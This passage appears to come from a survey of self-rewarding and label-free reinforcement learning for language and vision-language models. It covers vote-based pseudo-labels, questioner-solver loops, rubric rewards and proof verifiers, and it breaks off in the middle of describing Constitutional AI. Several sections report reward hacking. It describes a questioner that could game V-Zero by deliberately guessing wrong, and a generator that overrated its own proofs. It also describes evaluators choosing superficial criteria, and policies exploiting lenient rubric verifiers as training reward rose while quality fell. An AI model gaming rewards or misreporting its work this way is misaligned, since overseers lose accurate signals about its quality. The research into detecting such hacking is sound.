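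| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.65 |
| Majority vote | 24.45 |
| Answer frequency | 22.85 |
| Judge's score | 24.20 |
| Majority vote and judge | 25.55 |
| Answer frequency and judge | 26.90 |
| Full method, with the last step | 27.55 |

Rewarding frequency alone hardly helped, but adding a judge with so little influence raised the average by four points. One likely reason is that the judge can give different scores to rollouts with the same answer. When all eight rollouts agree, frequency alone rewards them equally and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Any difference in the judge's scores restores a signal, and GRPO enlarges even a small difference because it divides by the standard deviation.

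On MathVision, the full method raised accuracy from 25.0% to 30.9%, a gain of only 18 problems because the test has 304. DynaMath gives firmer evidence because it has 5,010 variants of 501 problems. Accuracy there rose from 20.3% to 24.2% with the full method and to 21.4% with voting. Across five benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 34.6%. Depending on the training set, the full method averaged 37.0–37.9%, compared with 35.4–36.1% for MM-UPT and 37.5–37.7% for GRPO with correct answers. Training with the full method took about 1.4 times as long as with either alternative.

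Voting made some models worse. Wu and colleagues tested six other untrained models. Voting lowered both scores for two of them and one score for a third:

| Model | MathVision: untrained, vote, full method | DynaMath: untrained, vote, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8, 9.6, 16.3 | 6.8, 4.2, 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0, 51.7, 53.5 | 48.2, 46.8, 50.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8, 48.2, 50.4 | 38.6, 37.2, 40.8 |

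Voting probably hurt the smallest model because its most common answer was so often wrong. That can't fully explain the result for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was the most accurate of the six before training. Voting on geometry problems could also harm other visual skills. After training on the GeoQA dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about charts fell from 85.7% to 82.6% with voting, but rose to 86.3% with the full method.

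The judge probably does not improve results by making the policy use the image more. Visual grounding is a small part of the judge's score, which itself has little influence on the reward, so a rollout that scores zero for grounding loses only about 2% of its reward. The paper has no ablation that removes this criterion.

The frozen judge also shares the initial policy's blind spots. In one geometry problem, four points divide the sides of a nine-foot square in the ratio 1:2, and the model must find the area of the quadrilateral they form. The correct answer is 45 square feet, but the model assumed that the quadrilateral had sides of 6 feet and answered 36, both before and after training. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a wrong consensus, in which the policy's most common answer is wrong and the judge scores it highly.

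Training made the policy and the judge agree more often. On a batch of geometry problems, the policy's most frequent answer matched the judge's top choice 41.2% of the time before training and 73.8% afterwards. The judge's top choice was at first right 3.9 percentage points more often than the most frequent answer, but this gap shrank to 1.7 points by the end, so the judge had less to correct. The policy's answers also became less varied. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, averaged over the two benchmarks, fell from 57% to 54%, compared with 48% after training with voting and 53% after training with correct answers.

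A different model can sometimes identify the right answer when a model's majority answer is wrong. In the experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues, an 8B Qwen3-VL model answered 500 hard questions about photos, 16 times each. Its majority answer was right on 66.8% of them. Choosing the response to which the 2B model assigned the highest probability raised this to 76.0%, even though the same kind of score had been little better than guessing on VL-RewardBench. These experiments used the scores only to select among finished responses, not for training.

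### A reward model without preference labels

The main subject of *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, is a reward model that learns without human preference labels. Its authors start from a frozen Qwen3-VL model and read the internal vectors $h_t$ that one of its middle layers produces for each token of a response $y$. A single set of weights $w$ turns their average into a reward:

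$$r(x,y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} h_t.$$

For the 2B model, $w$ has 2,048 numbers, and these are all that training changes.

Each training example pairs a human-written caption with an altered copy. A program might change "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". It can also shuffle a caption's sentences, attach the end of another caption or substitute the caption of a different picture. The original is always treated as the better caption, and the weights are trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss as an ordinary reward model. On VL-RewardBench, the 32B version chose the better response 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The team used human preference labels only to choose the layer, which they did on another benchmark. In the 4B model, the best layer beat the last one by 5.8 points.

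Editing a caption isolates the changed fact, because both versions have the same author and style. When the team instead paired human captions with the model's own captions of the same pictures, the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench fell to 36%, well below chance. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses.

This method resembles self-reward but isn't a full self-rewarding loop. The reward draws on a vision-language model's own internal vectors, but people wrote the preferred captions, and a separate set of weights was trained to score them. The main experiments also don't use the reward model to update a policy.

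The team did try one round of policy training, in which a 2B model wrote candidate responses, the 8B reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the 2B model on those pairs. The share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Training on random pairs lowered it to 41.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the reward. The reward model's pairs also made the captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for errors. Zhou and colleagues' CSR experiments had no random control, so some of their reductions may not have come from the scores. Random pairs are unlikely to explain them fully, though, because they were far larger.

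A high benchmark score did not make the reward model useful for choosing captions either. When the 8B version picked one of 16 captions, its choices contained absent objects slightly more often than the policy's default caption, which is written by always taking the most likely token. The team then trained a 2B version on the policy's own responses, which programs had sorted into right and wrong using answer keys and lists of the objects in each photo. This version had the most outside information about the policy's mistakes, and it helped the most. It lowered the rate of absent objects by 5.1 points compared with the default caption, although its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 67.9% of the 2B version trained on edited captions. Part of the improvement is to be expected, because CHAIR both labelled the training captions and measured the result.

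## What happens when the model also writes its own training questions?

Most of the methods so far, whether they use votes, confidence measures or image scores, took their questions from existing datasets. The model in the original self-rewarding loop wrote new prompts, but it was not rewarded for writing useful ones. In 2025 researchers began to train models to write questions too. One copy of a model, the *questioner*, writes problems, and another copy, the *solver*, answers them. Training then needs no questions or answers from humans, and the problems can get harder as the solver improves.

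### The questioner-solver loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built such a loop for mathematics, and several later systems adapted it. Both copies start from the same pretrained model. Each round has four steps:

1. The questioner writes problems and a frozen solver answers each one ten times. GRPO trains the questioner with a reward that peaks when the most common answer gets half of the votes.
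2. The updated questioner writes 8,000 problems. The solver answers each ten times, and a majority vote supplies the pseudo-label.
3. A program keeps the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO trains the solver on these problems, rewarding answers that match the pseudo-label.

If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the questioner earns

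$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for writing near-duplicates of other problems in the batch. The reward has a sensible purpose, because GRPO learns most from an even split and nothing from unanimous answers. But an even split is also where a vote says least about which answer is right. Suppose the solver is perfectly calibrated, so that $\hat{p}$ is also the chance that its most common answer is correct:

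| Votes for the top answer, out of ten | Questioner's reward | Chance that the label is right | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | no |
| 8 | 0.4 | 80% | no |
| 7 | 0.6 | 70% | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 30% | yes |

The questioner gets no reward for a problem when the votes for its label are unanimous, and the maximum reward when only half the votes support the label. Badly worded problems also split the vote, so a high reward can mean that a problem is hard or just that it is confusing. The filter removes problems with the most scattered votes, but it also removes those with the clearest majorities.

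R-Zero still worked for a while. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round and to 49.1 by the third. Training the solver on problems from an untrained questioner gave 44.4, so rewarding the questioner helped. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 49.2 to 54.7 over three rounds. Removing the filter from the 4B run lowered the mathematics score by less than two points, but it lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, close to the untrained model's 26.3.

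More rounds eventually made every model worse. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round, while the 4B model improved for three rounds and then declined sharply.

### Running code to get the answer

*Absolute Zero*, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) released three months before R-Zero, avoids doubtful labels by restricting the questions to Python programs. One model acts as both questioner and solver. In each task, the solver must work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. In the simplest case, the questioner writes a program and an input, Python runs the program on that input, and the solver tries to predict the output.

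If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the questioner's reward is $1-s$, or 0 if $s$ is 0 or 1. One success in eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.875. This favours hard problems even more strongly than R-Zero's reward does, but the labels are as reliable for hard problems as for easy ones, because they come from running the program. The solver can also learn that its most common answer is wrong, which it could not learn if the labels came from a vote among its answers.

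Absolute Zero raised the scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Across coding and mathematics, it beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems by an average of 1.8 points. However, it allows only a narrow choice of questions. In Huang, Yu and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero finished about three points ahead of Absolute Zero in mathematics, perhaps because it had practised mathematics directly. On the smaller OctoThinker-3B, Absolute Zero did better on general reasoning, scoring 16.0 against R-Zero's 11.1. The subject of the questions therefore matters as well as the accuracy of the labels.

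### Asking questions about images

The questioner can ask many things about a photograph, but running code can't provide the answers as it can for programming questions. The first systems for images therefore went back to majority votes among the solver's answers. The table gives the questioner's reward in four of these systems and their results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which all four used. Here $c$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, and $H$ is the entropy of its answers.

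| System | Questioner's reward, before other penalties | Average score before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | $1-\lvert 2c-1\rvert$ | 40.4, 48.6 |
| EvoLMM | $\exp\left(-(H-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2\right)$ | gains of about 2–3 points |
| V-Zero | $\min(c,1-c)$ if a quick guess agrees with the vote, otherwise $0.5c$ | 49.9, 51.9 |
| RISE | $\min(c,1-c)$ plus bonuses for valid questions and neglected skills | 48.2, 52.3 |

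The averages cover different benchmarks, so they don't rank the systems.

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, November 2025) applied R-Zero's loop, almost unchanged, to about 47,000 web images. The 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL gained most, rising from 30.6 to 47.3 over three rounds. More than two fifths of its gains came from HallusionBench, a yes/no test of hallucination, where its score rose from 32.8% to 90.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the untrained model probably lost many points by answering in the wrong format. The 7B model's starting score on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, also looks too low. *VisPlay* reports 23.1%, while *V-Zero* and *RISE* report 54.7% and 49.7% for the same model. Even after training, the model scored 38.3% in *VisPlay*, below both. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from changes in how the models present their answers.

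In *EvoLMM*, from the same month, Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) found that answers about images vary so much early in training that majority-vote rewards are unstable. They made training steadier by using smoother rewards for both roles. The solver gets a soft vote reward like EMPO's, reduced for long-winded responses. The questioner's reward is a bell curve centred on a moderate entropy $\mu$, so it still rewards some disagreement among the solver's answers. With five answers, entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all differ. The gains of 2–3 points were on questions about charts and visual mathematics.

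*V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) partly breaks this link between reward and disagreement. The questioner writes a multiple-choice question along with a quick guess at the answer, and the solver then reasons through the question ten times. If the solver's most common answer matches the guess, the questioner's reward is highest when the vote is split, as before. If it contradicts the guess, the reward grows with the size of the majority. This is meant to find questions that mislead at first glance but can be solved by careful reasoning, and such questions can have reliable labels.

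The team argues that this design prevents reward hacking, because on an easy question the guess and the vote will agree. That holds only if the questioner gives its best guess. A questioner that asks something trivial and deliberately guesses wrong would earn 0.5, the highest reward available. A filter keeps only questions with 30–80% agreement, so the solver would not train on these trivial questions, but the questioner would no longer supply useful ones. The reported runs lasted only two rounds. The 7B model gained two points, compared with 0.9 points from ordinary GRPO on the same images with human questions and answers. The 3B model rose from 43.2 to 43.9 and then slipped to 43.8.

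Xu, Miao and colleagues (May 2026) studied the questions that questioners wrote when nothing checked them. Over time, more questions had semantic errors, little connection to the image or no possible answer, and the topics narrowed towards counting and mathematics. Their method, *RISE*, adds a supervisor that judges whether a question is valid and whether the voted answer is right. It also gives a bonus for questions on less common skills. If six skills have appeared 100 times each on average and one of them has appeared only 40 times, a question on that skill gets a bonus of 0.6 before weighting. RISE switches between training the questioner and the solver every five steps instead of every twenty, so the questioner adapts to a more recent solver.

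Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 53.4 to 57.4 with RISE. The supervisor is the current solver with a different prompt, so it adds no outside signal and probably misreads the picture in the same ways.

The model can also make the images for its questions. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a third role writes code that draws a picture for each question, so training needs no existing images.

### Why the labels get worse

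VentureBeat reported that R-Zero's pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time in the first round but only 63% by the third. The accuracy of VisPlay's labels fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third.

The questioner's reward makes some decline likely. Each round of training makes the solver more consistent, so questions that used to split its vote no longer do, and the questioner has to find harder or more confusing ones to keep being rewarded. The questions did get harder in VisPlay, where the untrained model answered 39.0% of the first round's questions correctly but only 36.0% of the third round's.

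These figures are estimates, because nobody had correct answers to the generated questions. The R-Zero figure comes from a comparison with a strong language model such as GPT-4, and He, Huang and colleagues used ChatGLM-Flash. Both outside models probably make more mistakes on harder questions too, so their errors may account for some of the apparent decline.

The solver improved over three rounds despite poor labels. On the third round's questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% for the untrained VisPlay model to 45.0% for the final one. Labels from a vote that is right 61% of the time can still improve a model whose single answers are right 36% of the time. But this margin narrows each round as the solver gets better and the labels get worse. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to keep R-Zero's loop from drifting by showing the questioner a few human-written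 examples. This improves the questions, but the solver still supplies the answers.

### Computing answers from a description of the image

In September 2026, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the vote with a calculation. Their method, VQS, builds each training question in four stages:

1. A copy of the model, the *parser*, turns the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects and their positions or a table of a chart's values.
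2. A fixed program reads the record, writes a question and computes the answer. The parser then rewords the question.
3. A visual checker looks at the image and answers yes or no to each fact that the program used. One "no" removes the question.
4. Two filters remove questions that the model can usually answer without the image, and questions that the solver always or never gets right.

For example, the parser extracted the figures 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States from an infographic. A program then generated a question about how much higher China's figure was and computed the answer, 994. GRPO rewarded the solver's attempts that gave this answer, no matter how few did.

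The visual checker is the parser with a different prompt. "Program-verified" therefore describes only the arithmetic, while the facts that go into it depend on the model's own perception. The checker rejected 244 of 247 claims the team had deliberately falsified, so it doesn't approve everything. But an altered number is easier to catch than a mistake the model naturally makes. When the team had four other models grade the same claims, at least two of them rejected 26.7% of the diagram arrows the checker had accepted, 8.3% of the chart values, and none of the claims that an object was present.

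Human raters compared three ways of labelling the same 500 questions:

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Model as judge | 90.8% | 82.2% |

These percentages correspond to about 359 correct labels from VQS, 351 from voting and 373 from the judge. VQS produced only slightly more correct labels than voting but far fewer wrong ones, about 21 compared with 109. Much of its advantage comes from discarding questions when a fact looks doubtful.

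The checker's verdicts also train the parser. For each image, the parser writes four records, and it learns from the best one if the checker confirms clearly more of that record's claims than average. A parser could learn to get more claims confirmed without becoming more accurate, so the team compared its records with human annotations. Its score against those annotations rose by 5.0 points on photos, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams. Training the parser was necessary, because a solver trained on the untrained parser's questions fell from an average of 59.2 to 58.0.

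One round of the full method raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average score on ten benchmarks by 3.2 points, to 62.4, and two more rounds brought the total gain to 3.8 points. The 4B and 8B models gained 2.3 and 2.4 points in one round. When Heakl and colleagues reran VisPlay and EvoLMM on the same three models, the average scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.3 points.

People supplied none of the answers, but they wrote the programs and decided what each record should contain. The 2B model gained only 1.9 points when trained with ten of VQS's 70 families of question templates. The largest gains were on tests that require combining several facts from an image, as many of the templates do.

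### Self-written programs with an interpreter's answers

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, November 2026) tests whether a loop with reliable labels keeps improving the model, and whether the loop causes the improvement. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted each one's output four times. A program joined the training pool if at least one prediction was wrong, and the Lua interpreter supplied the correct output. Each round retrained the original model on the whole pool, and the resulting model wrote the next batch. The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

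On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy averaged over four repetitions rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, 13.8% after the second and 16.7% after the third. The first round's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. It had looked large on an earlier exam, mainly because that exam contained only problems the original model had failed.

A control run trained the original model once on 2,100 programs it had written itself, without any rounds of improvement, and reached 14.6%. The loop scored 2.1 points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6), so better questions from a better model may have added nothing. Most of the gain came from having more programs with correct answers.

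The model learned by imitating the interpreter's output, not from a reward. Schröder had earlier tried rewarding the model for successful predictions, but this hardly changed its exam results. A model that fails on most problems rarely gets a reward, but it can still learn something from the correct output for a problem it has never solved.

The improvement also applied only to answers without reasoning. With its thinking mode on, the untrained model already solved at least 47.3% of the exam. Related experiments on larger tasks showed no clear gain. After training on a larger model's checked solutions to software tasks, an 8B model solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks, up from 20, but the difference could be due to chance. A 27B agent trained for two rounds on its own experience did no better than the original, though the original already solved about nine in ten of the test tasks.

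## Can a model grade itself on tasks that have no checkable answer?

An interpreter can check an answer about what a program prints, but no tool can check a cover letter, medical advice or a research report in the same way, and majority votes don't work on them either. For such tasks, many developers now use a *rubric reward*. A judge checks each response against a written list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted average of its verdicts.

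### Criteria, verdicts and an average

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for a desirable property and negative for a mistake. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that property or mistake in the response and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

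Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric and the three responses below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Advises a clean, loose dressing | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Recommends ice or butter | −4 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 12/14 = 0.86 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

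B contains the most advice but loses four points for the harmful tip, so A scores highest. GRPO would give the three responses advantages of about +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07.

A rubric reward is a self-reward only if the policy or a copy of it judges responses against the rubric, regardless of who wrote the criteria. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, while *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to state its own criteria and weights before scoring responses from 1 to 10.

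### What developers say they do

The developers of several large open models say they use self-judging. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek let programs check answers wherever possible when it trained DeepSeek-V3. For open-ended questions, it used the model's own verdicts, combined by voting and guided by written principles. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 with one verdict and 89.6 with a majority vote of six, compared with 88.7 for the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Voting helped most on reasoning, where the score rose from 84.3 to 89.2, and left the score on ordinary chat at 96.9.

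The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report credits self-feedback with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but gives no results for a version trained without it. DeepSeek-V3 reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 50.5% for its predecessor. But it was also nearly three times as large, so the difference can't be attributed to self-judging.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its Kimi website describes a model that acts as its own critic on tasks such as research reports and bases its feedback on rubrics. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference datasets so that it could judge competently. One instance of K2 then used three rubrics to compare pairs of responses from another instance, including a core rubric for the main behaviours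 Moonshot wanted.

Moonshot continued to train the critic on fresh rollouts from tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and competition coding, to keep it up to date. The critic therefore regularly judged cases where its verdict could be checked. It is less clear whether this training helps it judge essays, since skill at spotting a faulty calculation may be of little use in judging tone.

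*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek went further with its next major model and dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself now evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations and gives robust scores, but its description of the method doesn't compare the policy with a separate judge. The judge and policy also share weights, which is how Liu and colleagues' checker came to approve more and more without getting better at judging.

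For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in different domains, then trained a single model to match their token probabilities. The released models therefore did not learn directly from their own verdicts, and any benefit or flaw from self-judging reached them through the specialists.

### Learning to grade proofs

A proof written in ordinary language is either valid or not, but a program can't check it by comparing final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write such proofs and to grade them. They began with the grading:

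1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5 and a fatally flawed one 0.
2. The team trained a *verifier* to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The closer the prediction was to the expert's score, the higher the reward.
3. A verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. Experts therefore scored the verifier's analyses too, and the team used those scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed problems exist.

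Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

The proof-writing model, or *generator*, started from the verifier's weights. When Shao's team first asked a generator to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest assessment as well as good proofs. If the output has the required format, its reward is

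$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verification score for the generator's analysis. Take $m = 1$. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the generator calls it perfect and 0.24 if it admits the flaw. A perfect proof earns 1 if the generator recognises it and 0.76 if it dismisses it as worthless. Honesty pays, but a good proof pays more.

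As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The team had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used meta-verification to confirm any problems it reported. In the last two rounds of training, the labels produced this way replaced human labels entirely, and the team found that they agreed well with expert judgement.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using many parallel attempts and rounds of revision. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. The method started from expert labels, and a careful reader can point to the errors in a proof. Both advantages are scarce in ordinary writing.

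### Can a model write its own criteria?

A model might also write the rubric. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (February 2026), Sheng, Ma and colleagues tested whether the criteria a model writes contain useful information. In their method, RLCER, the policy solves mathematics problems and also proposes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate frozen model decides which rollouts meet each criterion.

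RLCER keeps a criterion only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer, across the rollouts for that question. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right. If three right rollouts and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5, so RLCER keeps it. If two right and two wrong rollouts meet it, the correlation is zero and RLCER drops it. RLCER also drops any criterion that all eight meet, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The policy earns a further reward for the share of its criteria that RLCER keeps.

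To isolate the effect of the rubrics, Sheng's team trained a model on the rubric scores alone, without rewarding correct answers, and compared it with one trained on random scores between 0 and 1. Accuracy on two mathematics contests rose steadily with the rubric scores, but with random scores it did not improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. The rubric criteria were therefore informative, but they had been selected using the answer key, so the "rubric only" reward still contained an outside signal.

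When Sheng and colleagues added the rubric reward to ordinary training with correct answers, the average score over seven tests rose by a further 1.3 points for an 8B model and 0.9 points for a 4B model. They trained only on mathematics and say the effect on tasks without verifiable answers is unknown.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tasks with no checkable answer. Its 8B model writes a rubric before each response, and a separate trained verifier checks the response against it. Rewarding the model for meeting its own rubrics raised its average on three instruction-following benchmarks from 53.2 to 57.2, compared with 56.8 when the reward used reference rubrics from a dataset. The reference rubrics did better on two benchmarks with more open-ended tasks. With them, the model met 47.8% of the criteria on EvalAgent and scored 4.69 out of ten on WildBench,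 compared with 43.0% and 4.33 with its own rubrics.

The model seems to have learned to follow its own rubrics more closely without learning to write better ones. When Yu and colleagues gave its rubrics to another model as a guide to judging, that model was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% when it used rubrics written before reinforcement learning. Training on the reference rubrics raised accuracy to 74.6%.

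A model that writes its own rubric can also make the test easier. To prevent this, the team added a reward for writing about ten criteria. Without this reward, a version trained on both kinds of rubric merged several requirements into one and wrote an average of 4.5 criteria on EvalAgent instead of 8.3. Its score fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

### One model that writes and evaluates reports

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, let one model choose the criteria, write the reports and give the verdicts. Their method, SCORE, appeared in June 2026. For each research question, the model first acts as an evaluator and picks criteria and weights. It then acts as a solver, which searches for evidence and writes eight reports. The evaluator may look up more evidence before it scores them. A report's reward is

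$$R = a\Big(1 + \sum_j w_j s_j\Big),$$

where $a$ is a score for its overall validity and $s_j$ its score on criterion $j$. Because $a$ multiplies everything else, polish can't easily make up for unreliable content. A fully valid report ($a = 1$) with a weighted score of 0.6 earns 1.6, while a half-valid one with 0.9 earns 0.95.

The evaluator's reward is higher when the eight reports reach similar conclusions. This favours criteria that lead to stable results, whether or not the results are true. In one ablation, the team froze the solver and kept training the evaluator, which learned to choose superficial criteria that made the reports more alike. The share of valid citations then fell sharply.

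The table shows overall scores on DeepResearchBench, a test of long research reports, for two models in each of two search systems.

| Model and search system | Untrained | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-deep-research | 27.00 | 26.13 | 30.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-deep-research | 31.92 | 33.91 | 34.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-researcher | 28.92 | 33.58 | 33.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gpt-researcher | 32.00 | 35.85 | 35.91 |

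SCORE improved all four combinations, but in three of them it beat DPO by about half a point or less. Its advantage in citations was much clearer. For Qwen in gpt-researcher, SCORE raised the share of valid citations from 36.1% to 66.2%, while DPO lowered it to 30.8%. The reports became less readable in all four combinations.

SCORE also relied on an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to adjust the range of criteria open to the evaluator every five training steps. The same model graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. With three reports per question, the reward hardly improved, and with ten, the model being trained collapsed. More rollouts also hastened collapse in He and colleagues' experiments with votes.

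### When the rubric score rises and quality doesn't

In work from May 2026, Mahmoud's team at Scale AI followed rubric training for longer. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rewards based on verdicts from either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. The panel also scored the Qwen model throughout training, but its scores were not used in the reward.

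With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising until the end, while the panel's score levelled off and began to fall partway through. To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria at each checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. This *exploitation rate* rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

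The pattern was the same on HealthBench, which involved neither verifier. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the verifier accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something implied as if the response had stated it, and in 29%, it accepted related material in place of the specific point. In the burn example, suppose response C says that burns can be serious. A lenient verifier might count this as explaining when to see a doctor, which would raise C's reward from 0.64 to 0.86, the same as A's.

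This study used other models as verifiers, so it doesn't measure self-reward directly. A policy that judges itself could easily do worse. Mahmoud's team also tested a possible verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than most policies in self-reward experiments. On medical questions, 37% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel had rejected.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

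A panel of frontier models is expensive, so the team looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. The *self-internalization gap* compares how the policy responds with and without the rubric in its prompt. For each of 300 test prompts $x$ with rubric $C$, the policy writes ten responses while it can see the rubric. A program then computes how probable the policy finds each response $y$ in both situations. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token, the gap is

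$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\,\big].$$

If a response's average log-probability per token is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.62 without it, its gap is −0.12. The average gap across responses is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote them. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the weak verifier's reward kept rising until training ended and so gave no signal to stop. A likely explanation is that a policy exploiting a lenient verifier moves away from what it would write in a genuine attempt to meet the criteria. Computing the gap requires rubrics but no verdicts, which would suit a self-rewarding model,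 but the study did not test it on a policy that judged itself. The team also ran each configuration only once.

The gap can't detect faults in the rubric itself. On medical questions with the strong verifier, it kept improving almost to the end of training. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the final model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

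About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to content, disclaimers or formatting that should be present, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. Responses grew longer during training and made more claims, including more false ones. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. A more accurate judge therefore does not solve this problem, whether the judge is the policy itself or a separate model.

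One response is to test the reward before training on it. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples, repairs it where it fails, checks each repair against all the earlier cases and freezes the reward while it is in use. A padded answer containing a confident error would make a good counterexample for the medical rubrics, but a policy in training may still find faults in the reward that the counterexamples don't cover.

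## Can a model improve its own safety this way, or does it entrench its flaws?

Written criteria can also describe how a model should respond to a dangerous request or act when it could escape human oversight. Researchers had a model judge responses by such criteria a year before the first self-rewarding loop.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. The team at Anthropic wrote 16 short principles, chosen in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and used them in two stages. The first stage is supervised:

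1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that people or another model wrote to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program picks a principle at random, and the model criticises its own answer in the light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
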